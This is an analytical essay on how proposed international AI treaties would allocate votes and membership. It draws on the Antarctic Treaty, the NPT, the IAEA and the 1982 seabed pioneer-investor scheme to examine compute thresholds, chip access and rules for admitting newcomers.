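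He considers giving every participant a veto, giving each country one equal vote, or giving extra votes for financial contributions, as the IMF does. All three could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions and only notify or consult the other participants, even those that contributed generously. The closest model is the F-35 fighter development programme, which had three tiers of countries with different financial contributions and access to the technology.

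This weakens the project's legitimacy, one of its advantages. Belfield ranks it above a purely American or private project on legitimacy because several democratic governments would take part. If they cannot vote, their influence depends on the terms they negotiate before joining and on their ability to leave. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but had no part in the decisions and did not get access to the bomb after the war.

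The allies could get firmer control through chips than through a promise of consultation. Under what Belfield calls multiparty control, the chips for a frontier training run would start only after every authorised party had approved the run with a cryptographic key. He compares this to distributing a veto. Engineers would still have to develop the feature, and governments would have to agree on who held the keys. A country with a key could block a run regardless of the treaty's voting rule, so the distribution of keys might matter more than that of votes.

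### National institutes as judges

After reviewing other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold above which models need oversight. They would also decide whether a model posed an unacceptable risk. If it did, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

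A newcomer could gain influence by building an institute with enough expertise. This costs less than training a frontier model, and influence would depend on the ability to evaluate AI rather than build it. Countries that could not afford an institute might share a regional one. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together performed similar functions. China would have to decide which of them would represent it.

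The treaty might still favour the leading AI states in practice. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings and sometimes to classified information, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. A country without frontier developers would often have to trust American or Chinese results on the most important models. The proposal also doesn't specify what happens if institutes disagree about a model, for example if the American institute considers an American model safe but the British and Japanese institutes do not. The treaty would need a voting rule for such cases, and its members would again have to decide who should have a vote.

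### One laboratory for the world

Some proposals from 2023 would have moved frontier AI development to an international body. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium created by treaty, with open membership and a system for sharing its benefits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can.

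In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) wrote that MAGIC would have an "exclusive mandate" for critical frontier research, meaning that nobody else would be allowed to do it. Many states could join the ban on outside development, while a smaller group took part in the most advanced research. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis thought that states without access to that research would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety.

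In the proposed consortium, the main privilege would be access to the laboratory. Members with access would know far more about the most dangerous systems than other members, and might shape decisions whatever the formal voting rule. The consortium would also make a national compute test useless, since no state could do frontier training of its own. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty rejects this approach and gives international laboratories no exemption from its rules.

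### Votes and compute compared

| Proposal | Intended members | Who decides | How a newcomer gains a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | All states | The United States and China, by consensus | It negotiates a Council seat |
| Draft accompanying the book | All states | A conference of all Parties and a council of 15 | It votes on joining and can stand for the council |
| International AI agency and chips agreement | States that meet the safety standards, probably without China | Not specified | Unclear, since compliance brings chips only |
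| Allied frontier project | The United States, its allies and companies | The United States | It contributes resources and is consulted |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Many states, including the United States and China | National AI safety institutes | It builds an institute or shares one |

None of these proposals gives a state a vote for reaching a certain amount of compute. They mostly aim to slow, limit or supervise frontier training, and a compute test for votes would reward states for doing more of it. The drafters would also have little reason to include a test if they already knew which countries they needed. Without a test, a country that wants a vote has no fixed standard to meet and must persuade the states that already make the decisions.

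### Pax Silica and the wider forums

Existing groups of states similarly mix capability and politics. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on AI, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. Its new signatories included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands when the United States announced its expansion in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries supported it.

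A seat in the American government's partnership seems to depend on both having something to contribute and having good relations with Washington. The Netherlands is an obvious partner because of its lithography machines, and Argentina has minerals, but the government describes its partners as trusted as well as useful. China is much more capable in AI than most of them, but competing with China is one of the partnership's purposes.

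In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. It creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The partners have little to vote on yet. If the group later decided who could buy chips, membership would become much more valuable, and countries outside it would have more reason to ask how it chose its members.

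The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 had two tracks. Belfield describes a large track in which countries, including China, shared evidence, and a smaller one in which American allies could reach more detailed agreements. As in Antarctica, more states could take part in the discussion than in the decisions.

United Nations processes include all member states by default. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommended that the panel report on benefits as well as risks to interest as many countries as possible. Such a panel can inform decisions but does not limit anyone's training runs.

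A framework convention, like the one on climate change, could go further. States would first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed protocols. One such proposal aims, among other things, to make decisions about advanced AI globally legitimate. Other researchers doubt that governments will agree on any AI treaty soon and would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary commitments.

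### Benefits in place of votes

Most of the proposals offer the remaining states benefits rather than a say in decisions. The US–China agreement would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, MAGIC would offer a share of the profits, and Belfield's agreement would offer chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. The NPT similarly offered civilian nuclear technology.

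Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its French organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. She also wanted a World AI Organization to set binding standards and rules for auditing AI systems. The infrastructure scheme would help poorer countries build their AI capabilities, while the organisation could let them take part in making rules before they had built them.

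American allies could also withhold what the United States needs. Belfield imagines a rival project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start. Belfield thinks the possibility of such a project might persuade Washington to include its allies properly. But he doubts they would carry it out, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

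## How thresholds favour early members, and rules that would limit it

Most of the proposed AI agreements would leave the important decisions to states that already lead in the technology. Other states might still benefit, and some might gain a say later. Whether they do depends largely on how much control the first members have over the entry rules.

### Less powerful or worse off

In a hypothetical example, a country with no AI industry scores its position without any agreement at 10. An agreement that makes AI safer raises the score to 16 if the country has a vote and to 13 if it doesn't. Without a vote, the country is less powerful than the voting members but still better off than with no agreement. If those members also stop selling it chips, the score might fall to 7. The country can complain of unfairness at 13, but the agreement has harmed it only if its score falls below 10.

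The starting score is open to dispute. A country that already faces American export controls may start at 8, so a treaty that leaves it at 9 is an improvement. Defenders of a privilege can also set the baseline very low. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable and think that only a halt to superintelligence would be enough. If they are right, nearly any agreement that works is better than none, and outsiders gain even on very unequal terms. That baseline makes a privilege too easy to justify. A more demanding one is the least unequal agreement that the leading states would have accepted.

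An early lead becomes entrenched when it lasts because the early members control how others gain the same status. If a founding member instead keeps its influence because it still does more research than anyone else, a newcomer can catch up by doing more. One test is whether a newcomer would qualify today with the record an early member had when it qualified. In Antarctica it probably would not, because the modest research output that satisfied the Consultative Parties more than 20 years ago no longer seems to be enough.

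### Control of admission

The simplest way for early members to keep their advantage is to refuse new members. Four states sought consultative status at the Hiroshima meeting in 2026, and none obtained it. Hughes and colleagues had already concluded that several states without a vote looked well placed to gain one once geopolitical tensions eased, which implies that these states' scientific research was not the main obstacle.

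Admission could require a large majority instead of consensus. Under a three-quarters rule, 22 of the 29 Consultative Parties would have to approve an application, so blocking it would take eight members rather than the one it takes today. Automatic entry would be a stronger remedy. The secretariat would check each application against published criteria, and an applicant that met them would gain its vote on a fixed date unless a large majority objected.

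Automatic entry would stop members from refusing an applicant for political reasons, whether good or bad. If Belarus met the scientific standard, it would get a vote even though it had helped Russia invade Ukraine, a Consultative Party. The drafters could add a rule on conduct, but somebody would have to judge whether applicants met it, and the members would probably want to do that themselves.

Each newcomer also makes consensus harder. If each state independently accepts 98% of proposals, adding the four Hiroshima applicants to the 29 members would lower the chance of consensus from 56% to 51%. This effect almost disappears if the regime decides by majority vote, because a new member then gains one vote among many and no veto. A treaty's drafters would therefore do well to settle the admission and voting rules together.

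### Control of the measure

Members that cannot refuse an applicant may still be able to redefine the threshold. They could raise the required amount of training compute as a newcomer approached it, or count only the kind of training in which they were ahead. If the threshold is an undefined phrase such as "most advanced", they do not need to redefine it, because they can interpret it differently each year.

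A fixed formula would prevent that, but a fixed amount of compute soon stops marking the frontier. The treaty could also fix how the threshold is adjusted, for example by linking it to published estimates of efficiency. But the members would then have a stake in what those estimates turn out to be.

Another safeguard is to make existing members pass the current test. An Antarctic rule requiring 200 papers over five years would have excluded the Czech Republic, which had published 153. The Czech government would have had good reason to oppose such a rule if it could have lost its vote. When only applicants face the test, members can raise the standard without risking their own votes. The leading AI states would probably accept regular retesting, since they would expect to pass, but weaker members might reject it.

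An outside assessor could apply the formula. An early dispute over seats at the ILO went to the Council of the League of Nations, which decided in India's favour, so an outside body can correct the insiders' choice. The assessor would need the expertise to understand the evidence and the independence to rule against powerful members. It would also need figures on data centres and training runs that governments and companies keep secret, and each additional person who sees them increases the risk of a leak. A suitable body may also refuse the work, as the Antarctic research committee did.

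### Chips as a barrier to qualifying

A treaty might admit every state that completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If its existing members controlled the chips such a run requires, they would decide who could qualify, even though the rule was formally open to all. A country with 20,000 AI chips might finish the run in about five months, but if export limits left it with 2,000, the run would take about four years.

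Scher and colleagues propose export controls on the inputs for making chips as well as on finished chips, so that a country outside their coalition could not easily build its own chip industry. They have a serious reason, which is to prevent a dangerous project outside the agreement. But if voting rights depended on compute, the same controls would also keep a harmless newcomer from qualifying.

In Antarctica, by contrast, members have sometimes helped other countries qualify. The Netherlands relied on other countries' expeditions, and Ukraine took over a British base. An AI treaty could require such help by guaranteeing chips to any Party that accepted safeguards. Belfield describes several safeguards that might make selling the chips acceptable. Chips could report their location, and inspectors could compare the hardware with the owner's usage reports. Auditors could also send cryptographic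 challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to respond in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would not need to see what the chip was computing to run this check.

Guaranteed access has two main drawbacks. First, a state could accept the safeguards, collect the chips and then leave the treaty, much as North Korea left the NPT before testing nuclear weapons. Suppliers could respond by delivering in stages and stopping sales after a breach, but they could not easily recover chips already in the country. Second, a right to buy chips is of little use to a government that cannot afford them. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

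Pooling compute would help with the expense. Three states able to contribute 4 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP could together reach a threshold of 10^26 and share one vote. They would have to agree on how to cast it, and they might lose it if one of them left. The treaty would also need to stop a country that already had a vote from lending its compute to several weaker allies and so gaining a bloc of votes. A simple rule would be to count each state's compute towards only one vote.

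### Control of amendment

Outsiders can accept an unequal rule more easily if they expect to revise it. But under the NPT, any of the five nuclear-weapon States can block an amendment that would admit a sixth. When amendment is hard enough, a privilege can last even if nobody defends it. For example, the 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board of Governors had the support of the General Conference but was still not in force in 2026.

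Compulsory reviews are the usual remedy, but their effect depends on what happens if the Parties fail to agree. Suppose a treaty has 20 Parties, five of which have a veto. If the veto continues until all five agree to end it, the others cannot remove it, even if they hold a review every year. If it expires after ten years unless two-thirds of the Parties renew it, the five need the votes of nine other Parties to keep it and have to offer them something in return.

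Under the NPT, the non-nuclear states had the most leverage in 1995, when extending the treaty required their votes. The review conferences since then have had no comparable deadline, and the last three ended without agreement.

An expiry date could deter the states whose participation matters most. A government may not accept limits on its AI companies today if it could lose its veto in ten years. It may also delay inspections or investment until it knows the result of the next vote. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting only the privilege expire, so that limits on training and duties to accept inspectors remain. They could also replace the veto gradually, for instance by letting three-quarters of the Parties override it after ten years and two-thirds after fifteen.

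### Open or closed

These remedies would make a threshold easier for newcomers to pass. In a regime meant to restrain a technology, that creates a problem of its own, which follows from four premises:

1. States value decision rights.
2. If a state can still earn them by acquiring a capability, it has an extra reason to acquire it.
3. If the chance to earn them has passed, that reason disappears, but the current holders keep a status that nobody else can reach.
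4. The regime exists to restrain the capability.

It follows that a capability threshold in such a regime either rewards what the regime is meant to restrain or fixes the hierarchy.

The second premise is true mainly of states that could decide either way about building. Suppose a training cluster would cost a government $7 billion and bring it $6 billion in benefits. The government would build it only if the vote were worth more than $1 billion. The vote would not change the decision of a state that would build anyway, or of a poor state far from the frontier that could not build. An open compute test would therefore mostly influence medium-sized and wealthy states, and a few extra projects there could still mean more developers to supervise.

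For AI, whether membership is open or closed also depends on the treaty's limit on training. If a state must complete a run of 10^26 FLOP to get a vote and the treaty bans runs above 10^24, no new state can qualify legally. The activity test then works as a cut-off date, because only states that completed such a run before the ban can have votes. If the ban starts at 10^27, states can still qualify, but the voting rule gives them a reason to train systems with a hundred times the compute that the stricter limit would allow.

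The negotiations could themselves cause a rush to qualify. If governments learned that a training run completed by the following January would earn them a permanent vote, some would hurry to finish one. The NPT's drafters avoided this by choosing a date that had already passed. An AI treaty could do the same, although a past date would reward states that moved early and offer nothing to those that held back out of caution.

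### The dilemma in the older regimes

The Antarctic Treaty has an open threshold, but the dilemma does not apply to it because its members want more research, which makes the fourth premise false. Ecuador set up a station after it was refused consultative status in 1989, and this is good evidence for the second premise. States sometimes acquire a capability to gain a vote, at least when it costs far less than a frontier AI programme.

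The NPT fits all four premises. Its closed class offers no legal reward for testing a bomb, but leaves India permanently below China. A closed class may not remove the reward entirely, because other governments can offer outside the treaty some of what it withholds, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it made an exception for India. Such offers can weaken the third premise. The same could happen in an AI regime if a state built a frontier model after the cut-off and the members invited it to private talks because they needed its cooperation.

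The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology, so rewarding reactors or medical research does not conflict with its purpose. Enrichment and reprocessing are harder to classify because they can also provide material for bombs. The experts who drew up criteria in the 1990s included the tonnage of spent fuel that a country reprocesses, so strictly ranking countries by those criteria could have rewarded a sensitive activity. Little was at stake, though, because a designated seat lasts one year. The seats also change hands so rarely that a newcomer would have little reason to build a nuclear plant to get one, and there is no clear case of a country doing so.

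The cases suggest that a threshold can influence what states do, but that this influence is harmful only if the measured activity conflicts with the regime's purpose. This claim is narrower than the premises imply, and it is a reason to look for a different activity to measure.

### Votes for safety work

A regime that restrained AI could give votes to states that helped the restraint succeed, such as by funding safety research, helping to verify compliance or controlling the supply of chips.

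A safety research requirement would be the closest equivalent to the Antarctic test. A country could build a research programme without training the largest models, and later entrants could qualify the same way as earlier ones. But counting papers would encourage governments to produce many weak ones, and some research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them more capable. Independent reviewers could judge the quality and direction of the work, but this would make admission more discretionary. Researchers may also need access to frontier models, in which case the states that host the developers would again control what other countries need to qualify.

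Contributions to verification are easier to count. States could train inspectors, develop tamper-resistant chips, analyse power use from satellite images or host a laboratory that checks seized hardware. A treaty might require, say, 1,000 inspector-days a year, which a small country could supply. The leading states might object that inspectors from rival countries would learn too much about their data centres. Rotating the teams and limiting what each inspector could see would help, but a state that contributed only to the less sensitive work might feel that it had a lesser membership.

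The treaty could give a vote to any country in the chip supply chain that refused to sell to states without safeguards. This would recognise the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which a test based on training runs would undervalue. But a country must have important exports before it can withhold them, so this is still partly a test of capability. It could also strengthen the barrier to newcomers, because suppliers would earn votes by refusing sales. Their restraint should count only if they kept selling to states that complied.

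All three tests would select states that had contributed something useful, but they wouldn't identify the states that could wreck the regime on their own. Those states might still demand special rights, so a treaty may have to give early leaders some power while making them help the states that come later. Governments attempted such a bargain for the deep seabed in 1982.

### The seabed's pioneer investors

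Large areas of the ocean floor hold polymetallic nodules, mineral lumps containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The Parties to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea control mining beyond national jurisdiction through the International Seabed Authority, according to the Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the United Nations Convention* (2025). The Convention treats these minerals as the common heritage of mankind. But several countries and companies had spent heavily on exploration before the Convention existed, and they wanted to keep the sites they had found.

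The conference that adopted the Convention answered them in Resolution II, which the United Nations published with the conference's final act. The resolution created "pioneer investor" status for those that had spent at least $30 million, in 1982 dollars, on exploring for nodules and preparing to mine them. At least a tenth of the money had to be for locating and surveying the site they claimed.

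| Who could qualify | Deadline for spending the $30 million |
|---|---|
| France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, or an enterprise from each | Before 1 January 1983 |
| Four consortia of companies from Belgium, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany | Before 1 January 1983 |
| Any developing state, its enterprises or a group of them | Before 1 January 1985 |

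The scheme combined a list of names, a spending test and two cut-off dates. The later date gave developing countries two more years to reach the same amount. India was a developing country too, but the text named it among the early investors.

Pioneer status gave its holders the exclusive right to explore a site of up to 150,000 square kilometres, about the size of Bangladesh. Pioneers would also have had priority over most later applicants for permission to produce minerals. That priority could have mattered a great deal, because the Convention capped total production and the first producers might have used up the allowance.

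Not all developing countries saw this as fair. In April 1982, according to the United Nations record of the debate, Madagascar's delegate, Ranjeva, called the protection of early investors "a great concession" by the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing states. The Soviet bloc objected, according to another United Nations record, that Soviet enterprises could qualify only if the Soviet Union signed the Convention, while investors from eight other states faced a different condition. The final text required the state or states that certified a consortium's spending to sign, but the consortium could not get a mining plan approved until every country its companies came from had joined.

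### What the pioneers owed the latecomers

Resolution II limited the pioneers' advantage with several remedies that an AI treaty might also use. One was to make registration nearly automatic. The applicant's government certified the spending, and a group of technical experts examined the application. The Preparatory Commission for the Authority then had to register any investor whose application met the conditions.

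One rule required each applicant to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Commission then chose which part to reserve for developing countries and the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. An applicant that divided the area unfairly risked being left with the less valuable part. The applicant also had to hand over its survey data for both parts, so latecomers would receive a site that the applicant had already paid to explore.

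Pioneers had other duties to the latecomers. They had to train people chosen by the Commission, accept the Convention's rules on transferring technology and explore the reserved area on request. They would recover the cost of that exploration with 10% interest. They also had to give back half of their own site in stages over eight years.

The International Seabed Authority's *Plans of Work for Exploration of the Government of India* (1998) names the seven investors that registered.

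| Investor | States behind it | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| Government of India | India | August 1987 |
| IFREMER/AFERNOD | France | December 1987 |
| DORD | Japan | December 1987 |
| Yuzhmorgeologiya | Soviet Union, later Russia | December 1987 |
| COMRA | China | March 1991 |
| Interoceanmetal | Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union | August 1991 |
| Government of South Korea | South Korea | August 1994 |

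The first registrations came more than three years after the first applications, mainly because claims overlapped, and the spending test, though clear, could not settle who should have a particular piece of seabed. Kotlinski (1994), in *The new order in the world's oceans and seas*, dates the last agreement on overlaps to 14 August 1987, three days before India's registration.

The later registrations are hard to reconcile with the original dates. China may have spent enough before 1985 and applied later, and Kotlinski reports that it had spent more than $60 million in all. Interoceanmetal is harder to explain, because its member states founded it only in April 1987 and most of them were not developing countries. The Preparatory Commission must have counted earlier spending or relaxed the rules. It could be flexible because there was enough seabed to give a newcomer a site without displacing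 anyone.

Interoceanmetal is also an example of pooled qualification. Bulgaria or Cuba would have struggled to explore the Pacific alone, but together with their partners they obtained a site. However, the Soviet Union backed two registered investors, and a treaty that awards votes would have to prevent this kind of double counting.

The duties to latecomers worked less well than the privileges. India was due to give up a fifth of its site by August 1990 but did so only in August 1994. It gave up the next tenth in 1997, five years late. The training programmes were small. Reports from the 1990s mention two trainees in India, three in Japan and three in Russia, and a developing country could hardly start a mining industry with one or two trained specialists. An AI treaty that promised training or chips would need to specify quantities and delivery dates, and should probably suspend the privileges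 of members that missed them.

All seven pioneers applied to the Authority on 19 August 1997 for approval of their exploration plans. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining rules, a plan was "considered to be approved" if the pioneer supplied its earlier reports and a certificate that it had met its obligations. South Korea lacked the certificate because the Preparatory Commission had finished its work, and the Authority accepted a statement instead. Nine days later, the Authority's Council noted that the plans counted as approved and asked the Secretary-General to take steps towards issuing them as contracts. The contracts had to wait for exploration regulations and a standard form, which the Council had yet to approve. Automatic approval on published criteria can evidently be quick, although here it benefited the early investors.

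Holders of pioneer status also acted together when the rules were being revised. The International Seabed Authority (2022) lists amendments that France, China, India, Japan, Russia and Interoceanmetal jointly proposed to the 1993 draft of the new agreement. China and India, though developing countries, sided with the other holders of pioneer status. A late entrant to an AI regime might likewise lose interest in making entry easier once it had its own vote.

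### Councils that need two kinds of consent

The 1994 agreement also changed how the Authority's Council votes, so that neither the capable states nor the others can decide alone. This makes the Council a useful model of a mixed council. Of its 36 seats, four go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to states among the eight largest investors in seabed activities, and four to major exporters of the same minerals mined on land. The other 24 go to developing states with special interests and to states chosen for geographical balance.

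If the Council cannot reach consensus, an important decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes. But the three groups of four each form a chamber, the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth, and a majority in any chamber can block the decision. Three of the four large investors can therefore stop a proposal, but one alone cannot. A majority of the developing states in the fourth chamber can likewise stop a proposal that the investors support.

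The IAEA's Board also mixes designated and elected members, but they all vote together. Its 13 designated members can block a budget only because they hold more than a third of the seats. If each group voted in its own chamber, enlarging one group would not change the balance between them.

An AI council might have five seats for states with frontier developers and 15 for elected members, and require a majority of each group. A proposal backed by three states with frontier developers and eight elected members would pass, but one backed by all five and only seven elected members would fail. The United States could not block a decision alone, and a coalition of states without frontier developers could not impose one on all the states that have them.

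If the capable group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would again have a veto. With three members, any two could block a decision. Members might therefore disagree about who belonged in this group as fiercely as they would about who belonged on a single council. The chambers make less depend on the threshold, but somebody still has to apply it. On the seabed Council, the whole membership elects the investors' representatives, but the investors nominate the candidates and so keep much of the control over who represents them.

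Two majorities are also harder to obtain than one. If each group independently supported 70% of proposals, both would support only 49%. The drafters could require both majorities only for decisions that might be dangerous to get wrong, such as raising a limit on training. An urgent inspection might need the consent of only one group. The seabed agreement has a similar rule to prevent deadlock over exploration. Once its expert commission recommends a plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes against it.

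### Whether the leading states need a privilege

Defenders of the early members would say that most of these rules are too strict. A state that leads in AI can refuse to join, and a treaty that treats all members equally might achieve nothing without it. Such a state might accept limits on the most dangerous projects only in exchange for permanent influence.

The seabed scheme offers some support for this view. The four Western consortia never registered, despite the privileges on offer, and at least three of them obtained exploration licences under American law in 1984. The General Assembly adopted the 1994 agreement to achieve "universal participation", in the words of its resolution, and the revised terms were more favourable to industrial states. Early investors outside the scheme could now receive treatment similar to that of the registered pioneers (International Seabed Authority, 1996).

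After the terms were revised, India joined the Convention in 1995, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia in 1997. All five had registered investors by 1991, so pioneer status alone had not persuaded them to ratify. A deadline may also have influenced them, because pioneers had three years from the Convention's entry into force in November 1994 to apply for approval of their plans. The United States did not join even after the terms were revised.

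The industrial states wanted changes to the mining rules and protection in the Council's votes, and exclusive sites gave them neither. A privilege can therefore be too small to attract a leading state, and its kind may matter more than its size. Governments negotiating over AI should find out which decisions worry the leading states before offering them a general veto.

They will also have to weigh a certain but unequal agreement against a better one that might fail. Suppose that a permanent veto guarantees that the leading states join and gives everyone else a total benefit of 12. A ten-year veto would give the others 15, but nothing if the leading states refused. The temporary veto is the better offer if its chance of acceptance is above 80%:

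15 × 0.8 = 12

At 60%, its expected benefit is only 9, so the permanent veto looks better. The leading states know this, so they have a reason to understate their willingness.

### Signs that the price was too high

The clearest evidence would be that the leading states had been ready to accept less. They might already have agreed to similar inspections in another treaty without receiving a veto, or passed domestic laws as strict as the proposed limits. Government papers could also reveal their real position, as India's 1968 papers did for the NPT, but such papers usually become available decades too late to help.

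Members could also gather evidence while the regime was operating. They could record each country's access to chips, the terms on which it bought them and its exposure to dangerous AI projects before it joined, then check every few years how these had changed. If a compliant country had less access than before and the leading states were still running the projects that the treaty was meant to stop, the country would have given up some access without receiving the intended benefit.

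The record of applications would show whether membership was really open to new states. One refusal might have a good explanation, but it would be much harder to defend repeatedly refusing states that outperformed existing members on the published criteria, or raising the standard only for newcomers.

The effect of these privileges would also depend on how the leading states used them. Vetoing a limit that would endanger their security is close to what they bargained for. But if they mostly used the veto to block inspections of their own data centres, or to keep qualified states from voting, the other states would be accepting unequal terms to give them protection they did not need. Some of the other states might then leave, buy chips outside the regime or start their own frontier projects. If enough of them did, the privileges would have weakened the restraint they were meant to secure.
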